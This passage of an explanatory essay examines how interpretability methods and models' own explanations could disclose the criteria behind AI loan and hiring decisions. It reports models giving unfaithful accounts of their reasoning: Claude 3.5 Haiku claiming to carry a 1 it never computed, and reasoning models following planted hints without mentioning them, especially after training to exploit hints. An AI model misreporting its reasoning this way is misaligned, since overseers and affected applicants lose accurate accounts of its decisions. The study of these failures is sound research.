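2. For the chosen prompt, add whatever corrections are needed to make the replacement's values match the original's, and keep the original's attention fixed.
3. Calculate the arrows. With attention fixed, the direct effects between features are simple sums, as they are in Ana's graph.
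4. Remove the nodes and arrows that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. Go back to the original model, suppress or swap the groups, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step matters most, because everything before it describes the replacement.

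### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, most people who learned addition at school would add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and then add the tens. Haiku can produce 95 without writing out any steps. To find out how, Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they knew exactly which of these sums activated each feature.

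They found several calculations running in parallel. One estimates the answer roughly. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates one for "the sum is near 92". Another calculation estimates the size somewhat more precisely. Another deals only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The model then combines these results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

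The feature for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. A single feature that detected "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, paired differently. If the input totals for the first two sums exceed the threshold, the total for at least one of the other two must as well, and the feature would wrongly detect a 5 there.

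To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of each group of features in Haiku itself and observed the effects on the other groups and the answer.

| Features they suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The last-digit path weakens, the rough size mostly survives, and the answer is 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The last-digit path weakens in the same way, and the answer is 91 |
| The rough size of either number | The rough-size path weakens, and the last-digit path is unaffected |
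| "6 plus 9" | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| "The sum is 95" | The answers spread over a wider range |

These results confirm that the two paths are largely separate. The answer 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

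Lindsey and colleagues found better evidence in a text with no sum in it, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the "6 plus 9" feature was active. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and the model correctly predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The same part of the model evidently does this addition in quite different settings.

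### The method the model described

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the sum in ordinary words, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. When the researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

The reply describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, and it is partly accurate about how the model got its answer, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But the graph contains no carried 1, and the size of the answer comes from the rough estimate, which is missing from the reply. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to do sums as training adjusted its weights. On their account, training did not require the model's method to match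 those explanations.

So a model can give a correct answer followed by a sensible explanation that does not describe how it got the answer. The explanation alone would not have revealed this, because a person who really had carried the 1 would have said the same thing. Nothing indicates that the model could report on its own calculation and chose not to, so we can't conclude that it lied. One sum also can't show how often self-explanations are wrong, which takes behavioural tests on many questions. The graph covers only part of the computation, so the absence of a carry in it does not quite prove that the model didn't carry the 1.

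In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote out the answer digit by digit. They found an internal signal for the carry that seems to vary smoothly instead of taking only the values 0, 1 or 2. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the amount passed to the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. Errors are most common when this amount is close to the next whole number, where a little noise can push it over.

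Wen and colleagues mostly used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a model's activations. A probe can show that the activations contain the information without showing that the model uses it, although a correction method built on the same signals did improve the model's answers. The results from Haiku therefore don't show that language models never carry, and Qwen's carry signal doesn't support Haiku's account of a different sum.

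The parallel design does occur elsewhere. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how Llama 3.1 8B adds by computing several remainders at once. For 6 + 8, the model computes that the answer has remainder 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10, which fits 14. It uses the same mechanism for dates. Asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers could change the month the model gave by altering these internal values, but only by making them many times larger than normal. For that reason, Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

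### Reach and cost

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including addition, and chose their published cases from that quarter. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The transcoders miss part of the computation in the MLP layers they replace. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so by their measure about a fifth of those layers' output is unexplained by features. This remainder appears in the graph as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but have no causes shown. In one case, a user requested malware in deliberately garbled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal.

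The replacement model also behaves differently from the original if it runs without corrections. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a smaller research model with 18 layers. Its best replacement had an error of about 11.5%, lower than that of Haiku's replacement, yet it matched the original's most likely next token only half the time on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. Even a replacement that gives the right output might compute it differently. When the researchers disturbed the same features in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but differed more with each further layer.

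The graph also takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't explain why the model draws on particular parts of a text at each point. When Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, it correctly chose 1945, but the graph showed only that a feature had marked that option as the answer, not how the model knew it was correct. Assessing a loan application is more like answering this question than doing a sum, because the result depends heavily on which details in the file the model picks out.

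Interpreting these graphs also takes a lot of labour. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Anthropic estimates that even prompts of tens of words take a few hours, and the transcoders must also be trained. A mortgage file can run to thousands of words, and a lender may refuse hundreds of people in a week.

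All these figures date from March 2025. The tools have since become easier to obtain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs for popular open models, and Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, reports replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. But easier access does not by itself reduce how much of the computation remains unexplained. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the whole field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list incompleteness and scale among the open problems, and are unsure whether current methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss. The 2026 studies of Qwen and Llama also used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

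The survey also covers methods that put activations into words. One of them, LatentQA, fine-tunes a language model to describe what a set of activations contains. This could save much of the work of labelling features by hand. But a language model also writes this description, so it could be plausible but wrong, like Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1. Researchers need to check it as they would a human's label, by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

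### What an account of a loan decision would contain

Suppose the lender drops its formula and has a language model read whole applications. A mechanistic account of Ana's refusal would have to identify what the model represents about her, including anything nobody entered, such as a guess at her ethnic background. It would trace how these representations combine to produce the refusal and support the main steps with experiments on the model. It should also estimate how much remains unexplained. To make a claim about its refusals in general, the lender would need evidence that the same features play the same role in other applications, just as the journal citation provided such evidence for addition.

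Ana could do little with this until someone translated it into criteria. Adding up the paths gave an exact translation for the two-unit network, but a large model's paths may not add up to anything short. A sentence such as "your postcode counted against you" might be true of one applicant and false of her neighbour, because a postcode's effect in the model depends on other facts about the applicant. The account would still leave out the lender's cut-off and anything a loan officer did afterwards.

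Existing studies of consequential decisions attempt a smaller task. They look for one internal representation, usually of race or gender, and ask whether it affects the outcome. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests, from work by Harding, for whether a pattern of activations really represents something:

- **Information**: the pattern goes together with the property, so that a probe could detect it.
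- **Use**: removing the information from the pattern changes how well the model does its task.
- **Misrepresentation**: planting the pattern where it does not belong makes the model treat the input as having the property.

The second test is the important one for Ana, because a model may contain information about applicants' race that has no effect on whom it approves.

### A mortgage model with equal approval rates

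Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found a case close to this. Both work at the Bank of England but write in their own name, and their paper is a preliminary draft. They invented 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, location, loan amount and ratio of loan to property value, and differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. They asked Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 48 layers, to approve or deny each one.

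The approval rates were 27.13% for Black-associated names and 27.27% for White-associated names, a difference well within chance. The model gave the two applicants in a pair different answers in only 22 of the 1,500 cases, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name. The name was an actual cause of the decision in those 22 cases, since nothing else differed, so nearly equal approval rates do not rule out that an individual was refused because of her name.

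At each layer of the model, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the activations for the White-associated name from those for the Black-associated name and averaged the result over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 near the end, then dropped to about 8 in the final layer. The difference is only about 1% of the size of the activations, but it is consistent.

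Next they *steered* the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations while it runs:

new activations = old activations + α × average difference

They took 32 applications with White-associated names that the model had approved and pushed them towards the Black-associated pattern. In layers 18 to 24, with α at 40, nearly all the approvals turned into denials. Pushing applications with Black-associated names the other way had much less effect. When they inserted the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, an α of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 decisions. They conclude that the late layers hold a real signal about race, which the model has learned to ignore rather than erase.

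The experiment passes the test of misrepresentation, but under conditions far from the model's normal operation. Setting α to 1 would add the difference that typically separates the two groups, and the researchers added up to forty times that. The stronger effect of the layer-46 pattern is also less surprising given that this pattern is much longer than the one from layer 24, so the same α makes a larger change. In the control experiment, patterns from pairs of names of the same race reversed far fewer decisions, but those patterns were also much shorter, which may account for some of the contrast.

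So Tripathy and Buckmann found something that *could* drive refusals, but no sign that it regularly does. This finding would matter to a regulator worried about manipulation or about what happens when a lender modifies the model, but it would be a poor basis for telling a particular applicant that race explains her refusal.

Such findings are still uncertain. The researchers applied ready-made sparse autoencoders at four layers and found no feature for race, although steering suggested that the information was there. It may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small. The effect of steering also varied between models. It worked best on applicants with Black-associated names in Qwen2.5-14B, the opposite of Gemma, and did not produce reliable reversals in Llama-3.1-8B, so a lender could not use a finding about one model to explain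 the decisions of another.

### Removing race and gender from a hiring model

Testing whether a model uses the representation requires a model that treats the groups differently and an experiment that removes the representation. Karvonen and Marks (2025) meet both requirements in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave commercial and open language models real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to invite the candidate for an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

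The instruction worked with a bare prompt, and the differences were small. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In the open model Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2% to 11%. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in one company's description was causing the gap, but the gap in the commercial models persisted when they removed it.

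They then edited the open models internally. From a separate set of invented scenarios, they calculated the average activations for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ. The edit moves every candidate to the midpoint between the groups on that direction and leaves everything else alone:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, v·u measures its position along the direction u, and b is the midpoint. If Black candidates averaged 6 and White candidates 2, every candidate's position would be set to 4. The researchers did this for race and for gender, at every token and in every layer.

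The gaps fell below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8% in settings that had shown no bias, and scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Because the edit only removes something the models had computed, this result is much stronger evidence of an actual cause than steering at forty times the normal strength. It comes close to a counterfactual explanation that changes an internal representation instead of an input variable.

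The edit worked even on anonymous CVs. In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks added to such CVs membership of an alumni network from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. This alone would not prove that race was behind the preference, because a college may signal other things, such as prestige. But Karvonen and Marks had derived their direction from scenarios unrelated to colleges, and removing it still shrank the gap, so the college was apparently acting as a proxy for race inside the model.

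None of the reasons the models gave for their decisions mentioned race or gender, including those for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed only the demographic signal. However, these reasons came from commercial models, and the researchers could edit the internals only of open ones. The study therefore does not compare a model's stated criteria with its internal causes for the same decision.

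Other work suggests that such directions do not always transfer well. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) removed a representation of race from two smaller models. Karvonen and Marks report that the edit cut the bias by only about half and worked poorly with differently worded prompts. Nguyen and Tan also warn that someone could use the same representation to make decisions discriminatory.

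An edit of this kind could help when race is not an input variable, because counterfactuals about the inputs then cannot include race. Suppose the lender uses a language model, and an engineer removes the race direction and runs Ana's application again. If the model now approved her, that would be strong evidence that her postcode had worked as a proxy for race, provided the direction did not also carry other information, such as wealth. If the model still refused her, the engineer would have learned less, because the model might hold the same information in a form that the edit does not reach, just as the autoencoders found no trace of race in Gemma.

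## Testing whether a stated criterion is true of the model

Whether a stated criterion is true of a model depends on exactly what the lender has claimed. "Your postcode counted against you" is a claim about how the output depends on the inputs. A letter that cited only Ana's postcode could be true even if removing the race direction turned her refusal into an approval, but it would leave out something she would want to know. "We first worked out what you could afford" is a claim about a step inside the model, and it can be false even if the lender has disclosed every input variable and weight correctly.

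### How a stated criterion can be wrong

The lender's published rule omits the postcode, which affects the model's decisions. Anyone who can run the model can expose the omission by changing the postcode, but a tester who changes only the inputs the lender named will never find it.

A lender can also cite a reason that had no effect. Suppose it tells Ana that she had not lived at her address for long enough. The model has no input variable for length of residence, so living there longer could not have helped her. A test can miss a real cause, though, if another cause was also enough for a refusal. Carl's missed payments and his postcode were each enough, so the tester has to change both to see that the missed payments count.

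When the criterion is a proxy, the lender names the right input variable but leaves out what it stands for. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, it would have been true to tell candidates from Howard and Morehouse that "your college counted in your favour", although race apparently accounted for much of the effect. The lender's one-line formula goes straight from postcode to penalty, so the connection with race could exist only in the past loans that the formula came from. In a large model, the connection could also exist inside the model.

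A statement can be too coarse as well. If the lender tells Ana that she was refused because of "where you live", she might move to another listed postcode and gain nothing. Too much detail is also misleading. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. For Ana, the right level of detail is "a listed postcode".

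Lastly, people rationalise. A loan officer might decide to refuse Ana as soon as he sees her score of 25, then look through her file for a reason to write down and settle on her temporary job. He may sincerely think the job is a good reason, but he would have refused her without it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 seems similar. A reason found afterwards can still be correct by luck, so checking one letter does not reveal the habit of rationalising. A tester would need to compare many decisions to see whether the stated reasons change when the causes do.

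People can also fabricate an explanation on purpose, to hide a criterion that they know they used.

### Causal abstraction

Changing the inputs is enough to catch the lender's omission and the irrelevant reason. It does not test a claim about a step in between. For that, Geiger and colleagues offer *causal abstraction*, a relation in which a simple high-level account correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a model's internal parts. They want to rule out "just-so" stories that sound right but have no connection to what the network does. The test has three ingredients:

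1. A high-level account, made up of a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others.
2. A mapping, which gives each variable its own group of internal values in the network and translates the numbers in that group into a value of the variable. The mapping can ignore some of the network's values.
3. A set of matching changes. The tester changes a group of values in the network and makes the corresponding change in the account.

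The account is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every change i in the set,

τ(network after change i) = account after change ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's state into the account's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the account. In words, the tester gets the same result whether they change the network and then translate its state, or translate the state first and then make the corresponding change to the account.

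The usual change is an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching. The tester runs the network on one input, the base, but sets a group of internal values to what they would be for another input, the source. She makes the same swap in the account and compares the outputs. The share of swaps on which the network and the account agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure only checks ordinary outputs. An account can get all of those right and still fail on swaps between different inputs.

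Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious method is to check each pair and compare the results. Take (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square) as the base. The answer is "false" because only the first pair matches. With (square, triangle) and (triangle, triangle) as the source, the answer is also "false", but because only the second pair matches. If a network uses this method, replacing just one of the base's two intermediate results with the corresponding result from the source should change the answer to "true". Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to work this way and used code to confirm that it agreed with the method on every swap. With three possible shapes, there are more than half a million ways to combine a base with two sources.

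Nobody can check a large language model this thoroughly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes research on such models as aiming for an account that agrees closely enough with the network. A high score on an approximate test can still mislead about individuals. If one applicant in twenty lives in a listed postcode and falls in the range where the lender's published rule and its model disagree, the rule predicts 95% of decisions correctly, but all of its errors concern people in Ana's position.

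### Two networks with the same criteria

Suppose the lender now tells the truth about the postcode, but adds that its model first assesses *affordability*, meaning income minus 10 for each missed payment, and only then adjusts for location. Two networks could lie behind this statement. Network A computes affordability, then subtracts 15 if the postcode is listed. Network B starts with income and subtracts 15 if the postcode is listed, then subtracts 10 for each missed payment. Both give every applicant the score in the lender's true formula.

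The source for the swap is Dora, who was refused earlier and has applied again. She has moved to an unlisted postcode, earns 60 and now has three missed payments. Ana still earns 40, has a clean record and lives in a listed postcode.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's first internal value | 40 | 25 |
| Dora's first internal value | 30 | 60 |
| Ana's score | 25 | 25 |
| Dora's score | 30 | 30 |
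| Ana's run with Dora's first value | **15** | **60** |
| Dora's run with Ana's first value | **40** | **−5** |

The account with an affordability step predicts 15 for the first swap, which is Dora's affordability of 30 minus 15 for Ana's postcode. Network A gives 15. Network B gives 60, because Dora's first value there is her income with no postcode penalty, and Ana has no missed payments to subtract. The account predicts 40 for the reverse swap, which also separates the networks.

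So the two networks apply the same criteria with the same weights, but only Network A contains the step that the lender described. No experiment on the inputs could have revealed this difference. The choice of swap also matters if the tester records only approvals and refusals. If the source applicant earns 100 and has a clean record and an unlisted postcode, Ana's run gives 85 in Network A and 100 in Network B. Both scores lead to approval, so the tester would not see the difference.

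### Whether the difference should matter to Ana

It is hard to see why the difference between the two networks should matter to the refusal itself. Ana would have got the loan from either network under the same conditions, and an honest letter would give the same figures in both cases. American law is concerned with the factors the lender considered or scored, and those are also the same.

The intermediate step becomes Ana's concern once the lender makes a claim about it. She might reasonably think it fairer for the lender to assess her finances on their own before considering her address, and so might accept the refusal more readily. If the lender uses Network B, she would be accepting it because of a false claim, since Network B never assesses her finances without her postcode. The EU court's phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" arguably covers such a claim, although the Court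 did not discuss intermediate steps of this kind.

The step can also affect Ana if people use it. For example, the lender's software might show the first internal value to a loan officer under the label "affordability". With Network A, the officer sees 40 and may decide that Ana deserves an exception, while with Network B, the officer sees 25 and concludes that she cannot afford the loan.

Simple algebra shows that Networks A and B agree on every applicant. Nobody can do this algebra for a large network, so a lender has to compare outputs on a sample, and two models that agree on the sample may treat an unusual applicant differently. Knowing the steps each model takes would help the lender's engineers or a regulator predict which applicants those are. But if the lender discloses only the criteria and their weights, and these are right for Ana's case, she loses nothing by not knowing which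 network it uses.

### A step the model represents but does not use

It would be easier to look for an affordability step by training a probe, as Wen and colleagues did for carries, but a probe can also find information that the network does not use. In Network B, a probe could predict affordability correctly for everyone outside the listed postcodes from the final score alone, because affordability and the final score are the same for those applicants.

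Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a much less obvious case in networks that they had trained themselves. Each network received a number N, a base B and a position D, and had to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The textbook method is

answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The formula suggests a series of steps: work out Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255 divided by 16 rounds down to 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15. Three ten-layer networks, trained from different random starting points, answered 99.83% of new combinations of number and base correctly.

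The probes supported the textbook method. At the place in the network that handles D, they recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variation in N / Bᴰ. The final answer appeared late, near the output, as one would expect. (Probes also recovered a good deal of this from the networks before any training, which should make anyone cautious about them.)

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output takes from that place. They ran the network on one prompt, but replaced what the output positions read there with the corresponding values from a second prompt. Using a second prompt with a different N or B never changed the answer, as it should have if the output used N / Bᴰ from there. When only D differed, the network gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output evidently took from this place which digit to report, and did not use the quotient that the probes had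 found there.

A wider search for the connections that the networks need supported the same conclusion. The networks mostly carry N, B and D separately and combine them only near the output. With about a fifth of the candidate connections, they still answered 93.4% of questions correctly. Darade and Thorat do not explain how the networks combine the three values, and they do not claim that only this set of connections would suffice. But the result does show that evidence many people would accept for "the model first computes X" can suggest the wrong method, even for a task with a known formula.

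### Many explanations of one network

Causal tests are stronger than probes, but they may not identify a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether more than one explanation can pass the field's own tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively by computer. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "at least one, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

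They first started from the network, removing parts of it in every possible combination and keeping each *circuit*, or remaining part, that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits and, on average, about 536 ways per circuit to read the neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, consistently with the neurons' activity. They then started from only two recipes and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each recipe. In total, they found more than 45,000 explanations of the small network.

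As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

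These totals overstate the trouble for someone like Ana, because Méloux and colleagues count the same recipe in different neurons as a different explanation, and she has no reason to care which neurons subtract her 15 points. But it is a problem when two different recipes pass the same causal test in the same network. It is as if a tester could show that one network worked like both Network A and Network B.

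All of these explanations reproduce the network's outputs, however, so none of them can leave out an input that makes a difference. The lender could not use this result to deny that the postcode lowered Ana's score by 15 points. It does make any claim about the steps between input and output uncertain, including the claim that a model treats a postcode as a sign of race. A mechanistic explanation would be most useful to Ana in testing that claim, because experiments on the inputs cannot settle it.

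### How much the mapping can do

The uniqueness problem gets worse if the tester can use mappings of any complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with such mappings and under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task.

The two-unit network from the start of the lender's story shows how this can happen. Its score is (income + 5 × missed payments + 10 if listed) − (15 × missed payments + 25 if listed). No weighted sum of the two totals gives affordability. But the second total is enough to identify both the number of missed payments and whether the postcode is listed. For example, 25 occurs only with a listed postcode and no missed payments, and 45 only with an unlisted postcode and three missed payments. A tester can therefore use a lookup table to do the arithmetic: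 recover all three inputs from Ana's totals of 50 and 25, work out her affordability, replace it with Dora's 30, and convert the result back into totals of 40 and 25. The network then outputs 15, as the affordability account predicts. With a different table, which also does the arithmetic, the same network outputs 60 and fits the account of Network B equally well.

This trick would fail on Network A if the network passed on only its first value and the postcode. A first value of 40 could come from an income of 40 and a clean record or from an income of 50 and one missed payment, so no table could map it back to the correct income and record. The proof therefore assumes that no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues argue that this assumption is close to true of language models.

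Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. Their task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which identifies the order of the names. Using a small neural network as the mapping, they got perfect interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task.

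Two findings by Sutter and colleagues suggest a remedy. First, a mapping's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data, so testing on new cases can catch a mapping that has merely memorised. Second, simple linear mappings followed the model's real progress during training much more closely than complicated ones. The researchers recommend linear mappings where there is reason to think that the model stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be.

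### Replies to the uniqueness problem

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation does not have to be unique, and point out that one may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a model. This standard can be enough for an engineer, because the edit that removed the racial gap in the hiring models worked whether or not "race direction" is the only correct description of what the researchers removed. It is harder for a lender to rely on this standard after telling Ana how it assessed her, because she can ask whether the description is true, and its usefulness to the lender does not answer that question.

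Another suggestion is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation for using one more neuron, and simplicity did not narrow the options to one explanation in their experiments. They are more hopeful about stricter causal tests, which would also require researchers to justify everything an explanation leaves out. But they accept that it may be impossible to arrive at a single explanation. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

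Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They think each network has a single ideal explanation, which they call its *ur-explanation*, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it layer by layer. They defend this with a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. The XOR networks are a problem for this argument because thousands of rival explanations did equally well on the available tests. There may well be one right explanation, but success on those tests would not identify it.

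Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the problem by comparing families of networks. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. In practice, they make variants of a model by altering parts that do not affect how it does the task, then check whether the model's internal values resemble those of its variants more than those of another model. If they find no difference in resemblance, the two models probably work the same way.

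They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their hand-written methods sort the list first, and two find duplicates by counting. These networks are a realistic counterpart to Networks A and B, because they all do the same job and got at least 96% of cases right. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting methods had an average similarity of 0.43 to each other, but only 0.01 to the counting methods. The measure also separated two families of language models that, according to earlier research, use different methods to complete sentences about who gave what to whom.

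People can detect that two networks work differently without first agreeing on how either one works. A regulator might build a reference network with a genuine affordability step and compare the lender's model with it. If the two differed, the comparison would not show what the lender's model does instead, and it would depend on correctly identifying the parts that make no difference.

### When two analysts disagree

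Méloux's networks were tiny, and large models might not have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in larger models. A follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), treats explanations as estimates that vary from one analysis to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how much this variation would matter if a company had to file the explanation with a regulator.

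Mahale used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the same kind of sentence about who gave what to whom. Researchers who look for a circuit have to make several choices, such as how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published options, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of the sort that the AI Act's technical documentation might contain. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in the late layers.

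Some of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at which layers they pointed to, the disagreement fell to 27%. Randomly chosen circuits disagreed more, so the method does better than chance. Statements designed for the person affected by a decision were not much more stable. Even the simplest version, with only two possible statements, changed in 39.5% of comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

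One objection is that the circuits might differ in structure but carry out the same computation, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports cases of this. Mahale therefore checked whether the circuits got the same individual sentences right. They agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, which suggests that these circuits, at least, were not interchangeable. But the study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale has not yet repeated it on a second model as planned.

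Mahale proposes that anyone who files such an explanation should list the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, and report what share of them leads to the same statement. A regulator would then only have to set a minimum share, without deciding which choice is correct. The most common statement about GPT-2 had a share of 41%, below the most lenient minimum Mahale considered, 80%.

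## Language models explaining their own decisions

If a language model refuses Ana's application, the lender can ask it why. The reply is a *self-explanation*, the model's own account in words of why it gave an answer. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length. Either text would be a very easy way to disclose decision criteria if it were true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 is a reason for caution. To find out how common such errors are, researchers have made thousands of changes to what models read and checked whether the reasons the models gave matched the effects on their answers.

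### Planted hints

In the best-known test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a complete explanation should mention the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts that hinted at one of the options, for example by saying that a supposed expert favoured it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these hints systematically changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that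 mentioned it, so greater length doesn't make an explanation more trustworthy. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

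These percentages depend a good deal on what counts as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In *Lie to Me*, models mentioned hints that appeal to someone's opinion 53.9% of the time, one of the lowest rates. But *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which searches the text for hint-related words, finds that these hints are the most openly mentioned. The difference may arise because a model can name a professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for its answer.

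The same paper compares the reasoning with the answer users see. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. So a lender that stores the reasoning and sends Ana only the final answer may be withholding the better explanation.

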